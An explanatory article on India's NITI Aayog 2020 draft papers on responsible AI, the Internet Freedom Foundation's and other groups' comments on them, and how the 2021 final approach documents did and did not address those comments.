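# The Internet Freedom Foundation's comments on NITI Aayog's 2020 drafts on responsible AI

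## NITI Aayog's two draft papers of 2020

In 2020 NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published two draft papers on the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) and asked for public comment on each. The July draft, *Towards Responsible #AIforAll*, proposed seven principles for AI in India. The November draft, *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*, proposed ways to make public bodies, companies and researchers follow those principles. Both drafts are slide decks with no legal force.

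NITI Aayog can only advise. The central government set it up on 1 January 2015 to replace the Planning Commission, announcing it on PMIndia, the prime minister's website, as a "think-tank" that would give central and state governments strategic and technical advice. *Objectives and Features*, the body's account of its mandate, covers advice, strategy and monitoring, but no power to make or enforce rules. NITI Aayog's recommendations take effect only if a ministry, a regulator or Parliament adopts them. Each of the 2020 drafts opens with a notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect NITI Aayog's views.

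The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital rights group in New Delhi, was among those who responded. It grew out of Save The Internet, a volunteer campaign for net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. According to Tactical Tech's *Internet Freedom Foundation* (2023), the campaign gathered over 1.2 million signatures and led India's telecom regulator to prohibit discriminatory practices by companies. IFF's comments addressed the November draft. *Going beyond hashtags*, IFF's notice of the submission, lists robust regulation of the private sector among its concerns.

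Both drafts build on NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a discussion paper that followed the finance minister's instruction, in his 2018–19 budget speech, to establish a national programme on AI. The paper was mostly about growth. NITI Aayog picked five sectors (healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport) and wanted India to become a "garage" where developers build AI products for other developing countries too. In the chapter on ethics, privacy and security, it recommended a data protection law and separate frameworks for particular sectors, but it also encouraged self-regulation and favoured lenient rules on liability. It suggested a negligence test instead of strict liability, so that a developer would not have to pay for damage merely because its software had caused it. "Safe harbours" would limit the liability of developers who had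 taken proper steps to design, test and monitor their products, and nobody could sue over a harm that was only feared.

### The July draft

The July draft covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited set of tasks. It divides the problems into "system considerations", the direct effects on people subject to a particular AI system, and "societal considerations", the wider effects of many such systems in use at once.

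There are seven system considerations. The first is whether developers understand how a system works well enough to deploy it safely, since a model can learn a spurious pattern, score well on test data and then fail in real use. The second is whether users can find out why the system made a given decision. Deep learning makes this hard, and the simpler models that people can interpret are usually less accurate. The third is bias, because systems learn from human examples and can treat people unfairly by religion, race, caste or gender, as Amazon's résumé-screening tool did with women. The fourth is wrongful exclusion from public services, which can happen even when overall accuracy is high. A check that is right 98 per cent of the time would still misjudge 200,000 people in a welfare scheme with ten million members. The fifth is accountability, because so many people shape a system over its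 life that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for a harmful decision. The sixth is privacy, for which NITI Aayog cites DeepMind's use of data on 1.6 million patients without their consent. The seventh is security, since attackers can tamper with training data or feed a system inputs designed to fool it.

The two societal considerations are jobs and malicious psychological profiling. On jobs, NITI Aayog singled out manufacturing and IT services and recommended tracking how job profiles change, retraining workers and changing the law. On profiling, it pointed to the Cambridge Analytica scandal and to hate speech against a minority in Myanmar, and it conceded that tools for flagging such material work less well in local languages. *Comments on the Working Document*, a response by Mohandas, Basu and Tandon from the Centre for Internet and Society, objected to the division between direct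 and indirect effects on the grounds that the overall deployment of AI can have a very tangible impact on people's lives. It favoured separating intentional from unintended discrimination instead.

NITI Aayog then concluded that legal protection "largely exists, but needs to adapt". It reasoned that many harms from AI are not new and that existing statutes cover most of them. The Consumer Protection Act, for example, already makes sellers accountable, but there is no framework for assigning accountability when an AI system is involved. NITI Aayog added that some fields might need their own laws, such as a requirement that a government office using AI in an administrative decision explain how it reached the decision.

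A few slides later, NITI Aayog compared Singapore, the European Union, the United States and India on three kinds of rule: guidelines specific to AI, rules for particular sectors, and general laws that also apply to AI. India's entry under AI-specific guidelines is "Not yet defined", and the slide's heading refers to "gaps in legal protections". The sector rules it cited for India were the Medical Device Rules of 2017 and a circular from SEBI, the securities regulator, on AI offered by market intermediaries. Among the general laws it listed the Personal Data Protection Bill, which was still a draft. Part of the protection that "largely exists" was therefore not yet in force for privacy, a risk in nearly every AI system.

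The seven principles come next:

1. safety and reliability
2. equality
3. inclusivity and non-discrimination
4. privacy and security
5. transparency
6. accountability
7. protection and reinforcement of positive human values

NITI Aayog drew its principles from cases of harm around the world, international standards, and the Indian Constitution. It based the constitutional part on "constitutional morality", a Supreme Court doctrine under which the values of the Constitution, not prevailing social attitudes, set the public standard. Mohandas and colleagues liked this part best. They called the July draft the first policy document of its kind to refer to the Constitution and fundamental rights, whereas earlier papers had paid lip service to "ethical AI".

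Tanvi and Prakash noted at the time, in *Summary and Analysis of NITI Aayog's Responsible AI Report*, that NITI Aayog had named the principles without explaining them further. A company reading the list could not tell how equality differs from non-discrimination, or what would breach either.

An abridged self-assessment guide in the appendix comes closest to practical instructions, and it follows a project from start to finish. When scoping the problem, a team should assess the possible degree of harm with outside experts, set up a way for people to complain, and provide for public auditing. When collecting and labelling data, it should check whether the data represent the population and whether the labellers' biases have affected the labels. During training, it should check that the model is not memorising sensitive data. Before release, it should compare error rates across subgroups and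 test the system against adversarial inputs. Afterwards, it should keep monitoring fairness and let third parties probe the system. These checks are sensible, and several are quite demanding, but teams assess themselves and face no consequences for skipping the exercise.

The July draft contains little on enforcement, and its text seems to have changed during the consultation. The copy on NITI Aayog's website recommends that a research institution manage and update the principles, but has little more than headings on sector guidelines and "institution specific" mechanisms. Commentators first read a fuller version. Mohandas and colleagues cite slides on ethical committees and on AI ethics in university courses, and a news agency report, India TV's *AI expected to boost India's annual growth by 1.3 per cent*, quotes a line about government funding for research on responsible AI. The November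 draft includes all of this material in expanded form.

### The November draft

NITI Aayog began the November draft from the premise that a single set of rules for all AI would not work. Risk differs between uses, it differs again with the setting, and the means of enforcement depend on which regulators a sector already has. It therefore proposed a "flexible risk-based approach", with an oversight body that would have seven roles:

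1. manage and update the principles
2. research the technical, legal, policy and social issues that AI raises
3. clarify what responsible behaviour means, through standards, guidelines and design structures
4. widen access to tools and data for responsible AI
5. run education and awareness programmes
6. coordinate the sectoral regulators, find gaps and harmonise policies
7. represent India, and other emerging economies, in international discussions

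None of these includes investigating a complaint, ordering a change or imposing a penalty. NITI Aayog explained that existing regulatory instruments are "best placed to enforce rules, standards and guidelines", so the new body "may serve in advisory capacity". It modelled the body on the United Kingdom's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Singapore's Advisory Council on Ethical Use of AI and Data. It chose the name Council for Ethics and Technology because it wanted the remit to extend to other emerging technologies, such as augmented and virtual reality. Members would include computer scientists, lawyers, sector experts, social scientists, civil society groups, industry and standards bodies, with government support for dealing with ministries.

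The council would have the most influence in its third role, in which it could work with regulators to set standards and benchmarks for priority uses. The government might make these mandatory when public bodies buy AI. The council could also write model tender documents that set out risk assessment, responsibility and liability. In its other roles, its influence would depend on regulators' willingness to act on its advice.

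Groups with opposite interests noticed that this design did not match the word "enforcement" in the title. BSA (2021), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services, welcomed an advisory council but asked NITI Aayog to remove the references to enforcement because they seemed to suggest a regulator. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights legal group, wanted a stronger legal basis for the scheme. It warned in *Our Comments on “Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIForAll”* that the mechanism would operate in a "regulatory vacuum" without legislation. It added that NITI Aayog had not explained how the council's work would overlap with that of the central bank, SEBI or the planned data protection authority.

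NITI Aayog proposed that public bodies have ethical committees to follow an AI system through procurement, development and operation. A committee would weigh the system's potential for harm against its benefits, examine the plan for reducing the risks, and recommend whether the body should approve the system. It would decide how much scrutiny the system needs, up to an external audit. It would ensure that people affected by the system's decisions have an accessible and affordable way to seek redress, and that the organisation protects whistleblowers who report unethical practices. It would also have to document every review, including the risks it found and its members' comments.

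The model committee has a broad membership: a chairperson, a member secretary from the organisation, a data scientist, a sector expert, a lawyer, a social scientist or ethicist, and at least one representative of the people who use the system. On paper such a committee has more reach than the national council, because it deals with actual systems before anyone switches them on. Its weak point is that it is optional. A public body "may" set up a committee, which then "must" ensure that a system follows the principles. NITI Aayog also did not say what happens if officials buy a system against the committee's advice, or require committees to publish their reviews.

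### Companies and high-risk uses

NITI Aayog proposed a lighter regime for companies. It argued that India lagged in private investment in AI, that nobody yet fully understood the risks under local conditions, and that public awareness and market forces had already pushed firms in many countries to regulate themselves. It said voluntary self-regulation "may be a good starting point", to be revised as the risks became clearer. Standards bodies would define "ethics-by-design" structures, and a "carrot-and-stick approach" would encourage firms to adopt them. NITI Aayog addressed the concern that compliance would burden startups by saying that startups abroad had kept costs down by making an existing leader responsible for ethics and using free courses and open tools.

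The government might make adherence mandatory for high-risk uses, which NITI Aayog defined as all uses with "the potential to cause significant harm to individuals". The Council for Ethics and Technology would list these uses with sectoral regulators and experts, and would decide how companies had to show compliance. Depending on the level of risk, a company would either declare its own compliance or undergo an independent third-party audit. Self-declaration would differ from voluntary self-regulation mainly in requiring the company to sign a statement. NITI Aayog left the definition of high-risk uses unfinished and invited comments on how to identify them and ensure adherence.

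The plan was less strict than some of the advice around it. That August, the World Economic Forum, which helped NITI Aayog run its consultations, had published *Towards Responsible #AIforAll in India*. The article describes self-certification as useful but no "substitute for a more direct approach", and leaves open the choice between existing regulators and a new statutory authority. By November, NITI Aayog had settled on existing regulators.

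Face recognition shows how the scheme would work. The November draft names two uses of it, unlocking a phone and surveillance, to illustrate that risk depends on context. It does not explain why the risks differ, and the underlying technique may be nearly the same in both. A phone compares one face with the stored face of its owner, who chose to switch the feature on. If the phone makes a mistake, the owner types a passcode or, at worst, somebody else gets into the phone. A surveillance system compares the face of everyone who passes a camera with a list of wanted people. The passers-by have not agreed to this and may not know about it, and an error can lead the police to stop or arrest the wrong person.

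Under NITI Aayog's plan, the phone maker would presumably regulate itself. A police force buying the surveillance system might have an ethical committee, which could call for an external audit or recommend against the purchase. A shopping centre running similar cameras would face mandatory rules only if the council classed the use as high-risk and the government or a regulator then imposed them. The plan leaves enforcement to existing regulators, but the slide that introduces the example lists sample regulators only for health and finance, not for policing. Although a committee could advise against a particular system, the November draft does not prohibit any use of AI.

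### The consultation

Sources disagree about when the drafts came out and how long the public had to respond.

| Draft | Source | Release | Deadline for comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | NITI Aayog, copy on its website | not given | 20 August 2020 |
| July | SFLC.in, letter asking for more time | 29 July | 10 August |
| July | SFLC.in, report on its information request | 30 July | 10 August, extended to 28 August |
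| July | SFLC.in, comments on the draft | 21 July | 31 July, extended to 28 August |
| July | Tanvi and Prakash | 21 July | 10 August |
| November | SFLC.in, comments on the draft | 18 November | 15 December, later extended |
| November | BSA | 18 November | not given |
| November | NITI Aayog, copy on its website | not given | 15 January 2021 |

NITI Aayog probably showed the July draft to experts on 21 July and put it online about a week later, which would explain the differing dates. The World Economic Forum describes that order of events but doesn't date the public release. A news agency report on the November draft in The Tribune, *Niti Aayog proposes setting up oversight body for AI*, carries the dateline 17 November, a day before the release date usually given. *Niti Aayog proposes Enforcement Mechanism for Responsible AI* (2020), a notice from the IT industry association NASSCOM,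 gives the date 18 September, which looks like a mistake for November.

The first deadlines were short on either account. India's Pre-Legislative Consultation Policy sets a 30-day consultation period, and SFLC.in cited it when it wrote to NITI Aayog's chief executive, Amitabh Kant, to ask for an extension to at least 29 August. The public had twelve days to answer the July draft, according to the dates in that letter. The November draft was originally open for comment for 27 days.

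The July draft mentions one expert consultation, on 21 July 2020, without naming the experts. On 5 August SFLC.in filed a request under the Right to Information Act to learn more. The reply, published in SFLC.in's *RTI Reply by NITI Aayog on Working Document on Responsible AI*, disclosed an earlier workshop on 13 December 2019. The World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution facilitated both meetings. The December speakers were Sanjay S. Sharma of Accenture, Amit Sethi of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and the Supreme Court lawyer Pavan Duggal. The July speakers were John Havens of the engineers' association IEEE and an academic from Arizona. SFLC.in reported that the only civil society organisations present, apparently at the July meeting, were two think tanks, the Observer Research Foundation and the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy.

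NITI Aayog disclosed more in the November draft, where it thanked its reviewers by name. They were a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, two people from Vidhi, Havens again, and the "Google Team". The list included no digital rights group. Google, whose products the plan would cover, had reviewed the text before the public saw it.

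## What the Internet Freedom Foundation asked for

The Internet Freedom Foundation commented on the November draft, the one on enforcement. It announced its submission in two short notices, *Going beyond hashtags* and *Ensuring that AI technology genuinely benefits the users*. Neither carries a date, but IFF presumably wrote between 18 November 2020, when the draft came out, and the final deadline of 15 January 2021. Both notices mention the July draft only as the source of the principles that the November draft was meant to enforce. They list the same four issues:

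1. the need for concrete overarching principles
2. the extent of the oversight body's role
3. robust regulation of the private sector
4. restrictions on certain uses of AI, based on risk assessment

These are headings without arguments, so IFF's reasons can only be inferred from the passages it was answering and from its later writing. Neither notice contains the words "binding", "law" or "rights". But "robust regulation" suggests rules with legal force, since NITI Aayog was already proposing voluntary ones. IFF was explicit about this by March 2025, when it asked the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) for binding rules and called self-regulation insufficient (Internet Freedom Foundation, 2025).

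Other organisations' responses are better documented. Mohandas, Basu and Tandon of the Centre for Internet and Society responded to the July draft on 14 August in *Comments on NITI AAYOG Working Document* (2020). SFLC.in commented on both drafts. The IT industry association NASSCOM held a meeting on 9 December at which NITI Aayog's team presented the November draft to senior industry leaders and AI experts. NASSCOM sent its feedback six days later, and the software trade association BSA sent its own on 14 January 2021.

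### Concrete principles

The November draft never restates the seven principles, though NITI Aayog wanted ethical committees to be accountable for adherence to them and the new council to keep them up to date. A committee member would have had to look them up in the July draft, which gives little more than their names.

Credit lending, one of NITI Aayog's own examples of a risky use, shows why that matters. A committee asked to apply "equality" to a lending model could require that it approve applicants from every caste at the same rate, that it make mistakes at the same rate for every caste, or only that it not use caste. These tests can conflict. If average incomes differ between castes, a model that uses income but not caste will usually approve the groups at different rates. Two committees could therefore reach opposite decisions and both claim to have followed the same principle. IFF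 probably had such gaps in mind when it asked for concreteness.

The word "overarching" is harder to reconcile with the draft, because NITI Aayog started from the view that one set of rules could not fit every use. It listed safety as the main risk for autonomous vehicles, discrimination for lending and inclusion for fraud detection in healthcare. BSA agreed and warned against "one-size-fits-all mandates". This is a good objection to detailed uniform rules but a weaker one to a few general duties. A bank and a hospital could both be required to give reasons for an adverse decision, while their regulators decided what counts as an adequate explanation. General duties would also cover fields where no regulator has taken an interest in AI.

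Mohandas and colleagues had already asked for more substance in the July draft. They thought avoiding harm was too limited an aim and wanted the principles to be framed around equity, empowerment, agency, openness and human rights as well. They argued that AI systems should not force people to trade one right for another, such as privacy for access to social protection. A welfare office that releases food rations only after a face scan would force such a trade.

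The Foundation also asked NITI Aayog to define "AI" and "user". When the police use face recognition, officers are the users, but the people being filmed bear the consequences. The November draft did not clear this up. Its model ethical committee reserved a seat for the "stakeholder community", but NITI Aayog described the member's job as representing the "user community". On a police committee, another police officer could arguably fill that seat.

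### The oversight body's role

IFF's phrase "the extent of the role" does not make clear whether it found the proposed Council for Ethics and Technology too weak, too broad or too vague. Weakness is a plausible complaint because the council had no enforcement powers. Vagueness is also plausible, because NITI Aayog did not name the government department or authority above the council, as it had for the British and Singaporean bodies it was copying. It also did not say who would appoint the members or pay for the "dedicated resources" it thought the council needed.

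The draft is also unclear about how disagreements between the council and regulators would be resolved. NITI Aayog asked the council to prevent inconsistent policies across sectors but left enforcement to the sectoral regulators. If the central bank allowed a lending practice that the council considered discriminatory, the council could publish a policy paper about it, but the central bank could ignore it.

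Coordination was already a practical problem. The Department of Telecommunications was consulting on its own "AI Stack", a proposed framework of six layers. One layer, for security and governance, would span the other five. The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi pointed out that this layer directly concerned how India should regulate AI in general. Mohandas and colleagues had a similar worry about the ethical committees. They liked the idea, but could not tell how the committees would fit among existing regulators or which level of government would house them.

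NITI Aayog had good reason to rely on existing regulators. A drug regulator already has legal powers and knows how to judge medical products, whereas a new AI regulator would need a statute and expertise in every field. But relying on existing regulators works only where one exists and has authority over the particular use of AI.

Industry also wanted clarity, provided that the council stayed advisory. NASSCOM first asked its members whether India needed an oversight body at this stage, then suggested in its final feedback that such a body could help develop a market for qualified AI auditors. BSA wanted the council to work closely with MeitY and to avoid recommendations that conflicted with the risk-based approaches of major trading partners, including the European Union and the United States. It also opposed separate Indian standards, which it said would make products costlier to develop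 and sell abroad.

### Regulation of companies

IFF's third point conflicts most directly with the draft, which favoured voluntary self-regulation for most companies. India had no other AI framework for companies to follow. In December 2020, a legal commentary on Mondaq noted that the government had not issued any national policy document describing one.

Under a voluntary code, a lender that uses a model to reject a loan application need not tell the applicant that it used one. If the applicant finds out and can show that the model breached the principle of equality, nobody can order the lender to reconsider or pay compensation on that ground. The applicant has to rely on existing law and prove a fault in a system that only the lender and its supplier can examine. SFLC.in criticised both drafts on this point, saying NITI Aayog had not made clear what remedies citizens would have if an AI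 system harmed them.

Voluntary codes also tend to miss the companies that most need them, because a careless lender has little reason to sign up. The Internet Governance Project (2025) wrote in a later analysis of Indian AI policy that voluntary measures are only as effective as the industry's intention and ability to comply and enforce. It nonetheless preferred contracts to broad legislation for settling many questions of liability. Contracts can work well between a bank and the developer that sells it a model, but they do much less for the loan applicant, who has no contract with the developer and little bargaining power with the bank.

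A voluntary principle carries no penalty for a police force or welfare department that disregards it, although the Constitution still applies. Mohandas and colleagues argued that the Constitution already requires the state to explain administrative decisions made with AI. They added that the state remains answerable for violations of fundamental rights when a private partner performs a public function on its behalf. They thought the July draft had given no thought to holding companies accountable, especially in such partnerships. They proposed contracts that would settle liability, specify the nature and frequency of audits, and state that the developer's source code might become public if someone challenged the algorithm in court. They thought these terms would attract companies by making their obligations clear before work began.

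NITI Aayog's best reason for starting with light regulation was that nobody yet fully understood the risks of AI in Indian conditions. Rules written too early can target the wrong harms and then prove hard to change. BSA likewise argued that prescriptive guidelines could be counterproductive in a field developing so quickly. But the same uncertainty led Mohandas and colleagues to ask NITI Aayog to consider a moratorium on uses that could do great harm and whose effects nobody could predict, until those effects were known.

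Whether regulators should wait before setting binding rules depends largely on whether the harm can be undone. A shop can easily correct a bad product recommendation, so regulators have time to learn, but a person wrongly arrested or cut off from a pension may never recover what they lost. Regulators also learn less by waiting if companies do not have to report their failures. NITI Aayog proposed that the oversight body study the impact of AI deployments with local communities and civil society groups, but it did not propose giving those researchers a right to inspect companies' systems. It said self-regulation could evolve "as the risks become clear", without setting a review date or saying what evidence would trigger a change. A binding duty to report serious incidents would have been a modest step that produced some of the evidence NITI Aayog said it lacked.

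The argument based on low investment is weaker, because NITI Aayog partly contradicted it. Elsewhere in the November draft, it wrote that unclear standards of responsible behaviour had "inhibited the growth of AI in India", and it listed liability among the matters needing guidance in both healthcare and government procurement. If a hospital avoids AI because it doesn't know who will pay for a mistake, a clear liability rule could increase investment. An expensive rule could still drive investors away. NITI Aayog did not estimate either effect.

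NITI Aayog's remarks on startups help IFF's case more than its own, since NITI Aayog had described cheap ways to comply. The objection to mandatory audits is stronger. NASSCOM's request for help in building a market of qualified auditors implies that India did not have enough of them, so a law requiring an independent audit of every high-risk system might have caused long delays and favoured large companies that could pay for the few auditors available. That is a reason to phase audits in, but it does not explain why basic duties, such as telling people that a model decided their case, should be voluntary.

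NITI Aayog also relied on public awareness and market forces. These can discipline a company when it harms customers who can go elsewhere, but they have much less effect when a bank scores an applicant it doesn't want, or when a camera scans someone who has never bought anything from its maker.

Self-regulation can still make sense for low-risk uses, and IFF did not rule it out in its notices. CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, also supported this approach in a later paper on AI self-regulation. It recommended that India classify uses by risk, drawing on Indian case studies and incidents, and keep self-regulation for the uses that suit it, with the government involved. NITI Aayog's plan was similar in outline, but its mandatory part depended on a list of high-risk uses that nobody had written. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2026) found that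 Indian policy still largely favoured self-regulation in February 2026.

### Restrictions on certain uses

In its fourth point, IFF partly answers a question from NITI Aayog's November draft, which invited comments on how to identify high-risk uses. But NITI Aayog was asking how companies carrying out such uses should show that they followed the rules, and a company that passed its audit could go ahead. A restriction could ban some uses entirely or allow them only after an authority has approved them.

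The notices do not specify which uses IFF wanted to restrict, or whether it wanted bans, temporary halts or licences. IFF was much more specific in 2022, when it called for blanket bans on police use of face recognition and on emotion recognition, as Jain reported in *Read our response to the Niti Aayog's draft discussion paper*. It may have held the same views in 2020, but the phrase "risk assessment based restrictions" is too general to show that.

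The phrase does show that IFF accepted a risk-based approach, as did almost everyone else who responded. People with very different aims could support one. BSA praised the draft for taking this approach and said the European Commission's white paper on AI shared the same foundations. The Commission was using that paper to prepare a new regulatory framework, while BSA wanted as little compulsion as possible. BSA asked NITI Aayog to limit even its guidelines for government purchasing to a narrow set of high-risk uses or sectors.

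NASSCOM suggested that India consider the five-level system developed by Germany's Data Ethics Commission. Applications at the lowest level need no special rules. Requirements grow stricter with the potential for harm, and the commission recommended a complete or partial ban at the highest level. The system therefore allowed for the kind of restriction IFF was requesting, but NASSCOM did not say in its notice whether it wanted India to copy the top level.

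Mohandas and colleagues, writing about the July draft, came closest to IFF's position. Their proposed moratorium included policing and the courts, and they wanted a human or a responsible body to make the final decision wherever officials use AI on people with much less power than themselves. Among these responses to the November draft, only IFF's listed restrictions on particular uses as a main request. SFLC.in, the other digital rights group, concentrated on legislation and remedies.

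Any such scheme depends on how the assessor defines risk. NITI Aayog defined high-risk uses by their potential for "significant harm to individuals", which fits a wrongful arrest or a refused loan but fits less well when very many people each suffer a small harm. A camera network that identifies everyone at a demonstration may not measurably harm most of them, yet it can discourage thousands from attending the next one. NITI Aayog had recognised wider effects on society in the July draft but left them out of this definition.

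Who carries out the assessment matters just as much. A company that rates its own product has an interest in a low score, so a restriction would need an independent assessor with the power to stop a deployment. Neither body that NITI Aayog proposed had that power. IFF's fourth request therefore depended on its second. Without a stronger oversight body, only an existing regulator or a new law could have stopped a dangerous use, and NITI Aayog had not identified a regulator for police face recognition.

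## What the final documents of 2021 changed and kept

NITI Aayog turned both drafts into full reports in 2021, under the shared main title *Approach Document for India*. Part 1 (NITI Aayog, 2021), on principles, came out in February, within weeks of the deadline for comments on the November draft. Part 2 (Satish and Syal, 2021), by two NITI Aayog staff, followed in August and recommended ways for government, companies and researchers to put the principles into practice. Like the drafts, the two parts have no legal force.

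The final documents are closer than the drafts to IFF's positions on the wording of the principles and the limits of self-regulation. They are only slightly closer on the oversight body's powers, and they contain no prohibitions.

| IFF's point | November draft | Final documents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete overarching principles | Relies on seven principles without restating them | Part 1 defines all seven and ties them to fundamental rights | More concrete, but not binding |
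| Role of the oversight body | Advisory council | Independent council with a wider remit, still advisory (3.46–3.57) | More tasks, no enforcement powers |
| Robust regulation of companies | Self-regulation in general, with possible mandates for high-risk uses | Self-regulation for low-risk uses (3.9), with possible mandates for high-risk uses (4.1.8) | Partly met |
| Restrictions on certain uses | No prohibited uses | Stricter requirements as risk rises (3.7), no prohibited uses | Not met |

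### The principles

The July draft, NITI Aayog's *Working Document* (2020), listed the seven principles under a single aim, that AI should be "used beneficially". Part 1 keeps the seven headings, but under its new aim developers should design AI systems in a way that "enables fundamental rights". The old aim did not specify who should benefit, so a fraud detector that saved a welfare scheme a lot of money could count as beneficial even if it cut off some people who qualified for help. The rights-based aim requires developers to take account of those people.

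NITI Aayog matched the risks of AI to articles of the Constitution. Article 14 guarantees equality before the law, Articles 15 and 16 prohibit discrimination, and courts have read rights to privacy and healthcare into the right to life in Article 21. NITI Aayog also cited Article 38, which tells the state to reduce inequalities in income and opportunity. Article 38 gives weaker support because it is a directive principle, which courts cannot enforce.

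Part 1 also keeps the July draft's appeal to constitutional morality, which puts the Constitution's values above prevailing social attitudes. NITI Aayog named two cases, *Naz Foundation* and *Navtej Johar*, both about Section 377 of the Indian Penal Code, a colonial law that made gay sex a crime. In *Naz Foundation* (2009), the Delhi High Court held that public disapproval could not justify restricting fundamental rights, and it stopped the section from applying to consenting adults in private. The Supreme Court reached the same result in *Navtej Johar* (2018). NITI Aayog credited the Supreme Court with both cases, although that court had reversed the *Naz Foundation* ruling in 2013.

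The doctrine of constitutional morality suits AI well, because a model trained on past human decisions tends to reproduce any prejudices that shaped them. An employer could not defend a biased hiring model by saying that it reflects what society prefers. But the seventh principle requires that AI "not disturb in any way social harmony in community relationships". A matchmaking app that suggests partners from other castes might disturb social harmony in some villages, so the principle, read literally, would count against an app that constitutional morality would protect.

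The other definitions are more useful. Equality means treating people alike when their circumstances are alike in the ways that matter to the decision. Non-discrimination means not denying a qualified person an opportunity because of their identity, and not deepening historic divisions such as caste. The first definition seems to allow the lending model that uses income but not caste, because income is relevant to repayment. The second might not, if the model approves far fewer people from castes that discrimination has kept poor. Two ethical committees could still disagree about the model, but they could at least argue from the same text. Part 1's self-assessment guide leaves the choice of fairness goals to each project and advises buyers to write them into the procurement document.

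The most concrete wording concerns what should happen when a system causes harm. The safety principle calls for redress, care and compensation. Non-discrimination includes a complaints procedure that everyone can afford and use after an adverse decision. Accountability includes risk and impact assessments and an auditing process, with outside auditors if required. At least on paper, these provisions address SFLC.in's complaint that the November draft did not clarify remedies. Parliament could make several of them legal duties with little rewriting.

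Satish and Syal left all of these out when they restated the principles in Part 2, which covers implementation. On accountability, they wrote only that everyone involved "must be responsible for their actions". An official who read only Part 2 would not learn that the principles call for compensation or impact assessments.

IFF had also asked for definitions of "AI" and "user". Part 1 reuses the broad definition of AI from the 2018 strategy, a "constellation of technologies" that let machines sense, comprehend and act. It improves on the July draft's question of whether "users" could understand a system's decision by replacing "users" with "relevant stakeholders", who include regulators, auditors and the people the decision affects.

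Basing the principles on the Constitution does not make them binding on companies. Fundamental rights mostly restrain the state, so someone rejected by a private lender usually cannot rely on them. NITI Aayog argued that existing anti-discrimination law would also cover decisions made with AI, because that law does not mention how decisions are made. It thought this was especially true where the body using AI already had a legal duty to be unbiased, which helps a welfare claimant more than a loan applicant.

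### An independent council that still advises

In paragraph 3.51 of Part 2, Satish and Syal describe the Council for Ethics and Technology as an "independent and empowered think tank". NITI Aayog's November draft, the *Working Document* on enforcement, had not called the council independent. But Part 2 still gives the council no enforcement powers (3.46 to 3.57). Sectoral regulators would keep their powers, and Satish and Syal did not want the council to become "just another layer of unnecessary supervision" (3.53).

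The council would have more to do, however. Its remit would cover the entire digital sector (3.49), and it would help ministries and regulators draft legislation on AI (3.50), a task not included in the November draft. It could also write guidelines for state-level committees (3.56), because Telangana and Tamil Nadu already had policies on responsible AI and NITI Aayog worried that companies might exploit differences between states' rules.

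Part 2 keeps civil society on the November list of members and adds an environmental expert, a national security expert and a cybersecurity expert. The environmental expert fits a concern that Satish and Syal raised about how training models affects the environment. They gave no reason for including a national security expert, who might scrutinise police and military systems closely or might speak for the agencies that want to use them.

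Listing members' professions does not make the council independent, and Part 2, like the November draft, does not specify who would appoint the members or pay for their work. It also omits the earlier requirement that the council have dedicated resources. In an analysis written around the start of 2022, the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi, also criticised the lack of membership criteria. It pointed out that MeitY had set up four committees on AI in 2018, including one on legal and ethical issues, and that none had included legal experts or social scientists.

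An advisory body can still have influence if it has the right to investigate. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, cannot make anyone follow its recommendations, but it can investigate a crash and publish what it learns. In Part 1, NITI Aayog described the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018. The board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, that the safety driver was not paying attention, and that Uber had removed a second operator from its test cars. The council would have no right to investigate, so if an Indian company's system hurt somebody, the council would depend on the company or a regulator to tell it what had gone wrong.

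### Rules for companies

The November draft encouraged companies to regulate themselves "in general". Satish and Syal narrowed this by sorting uses according to risk (3.7–3.15). They recommended self-regulation for low-risk uses but accepted that it may need supporting structures for accountability, transparency and complaints (3.9). Where the risks are unclear, regulators could use sandboxes and controlled deployments (3.10). A sandbox is a limited trial that lets a regulator watch a product before its general release, often under relaxed rules. For example, a few hospitals might use a new diagnostic tool for several months while the regulator counts its errors. Regulators can thus learn about risks without banning the product or waiting for large-scale harm.

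Part 2 recommends mandatory practices for the riskiest uses of AI more firmly in some places than in others. The introduction by Amitabh Kant, NITI Aayog's chief executive, lists "mandating responsible AI practices" for high-risk AI among the recommendations, and the conclusion refers to "mandatory adherence to the principles". The numbered paragraphs in between are weaker. Where a system could violate fundamental rights or is highly likely to cause harm, the government "should consider increased scrutiny and mandate responsible AI practices" (3.7), and later it "may mandate" them (4.1.8). A ministry could consider a mandate, decide against it and still claim to have followed Part 2.

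It is also unclear what companies would have to do under a mandate. On this point, Part 2 is less robust than the November draft that IFF criticised. It drops the draft's system of self-declarations and independent audits. It mentions ethics boards, self-assessment guides and external audits as options for companies (4.1.5), but the passage headed "Compliance mechanisms" contains only the November draft's tips for startups on keeping costs down. Satish and Syal also did not take up NASSCOM's suggestion that the council help develop a market for qualified auditors.

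Under Part 2, existing regulators would remain in charge "for the time being" (3.14), and legislation might follow as high-risk uses mature (3.15). Like the November draft, Part 2 sets no review date or trigger for change. NITI Aayog had explained its caution in Part 1, writing that countries generally reserve binding rules for matters they understand well and that regulation has historically lagged behind technology. But technical change is a weak argument against a lasting duty, such as giving people reasons for a decision.

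Parts of the Indian state already have a legal duty to explain their decisions. Satish and Syal cited the Code of Civil Procedure, which requires judges to give reasons for their findings, and a 1976 Supreme Court judgment that requires administrative authorities to give "sufficiently clear and explicit reasons" for their orders. They concluded that a public body automating such decisions would probably need AI whose decisions can be explained. They did not propose extending the duty to banks, insurers or employers.

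### Restrictions on uses

On IFF's fourth point, Part 2 improves the test of risk but adds no restrictions. The November draft defined high-risk uses by the potential for significant harm to individuals. Part 2 adds the potential to violate fundamental rights, and under paragraph 3.8 assessors should consider indirect as well as direct effects, and the people involved as well as the software. Camera surveillance of a demonstration fits this definition easily, though it fitted the old one poorly. It would still face only closer scrutiny and perhaps mandatory practices, and the police could then go on using the cameras.

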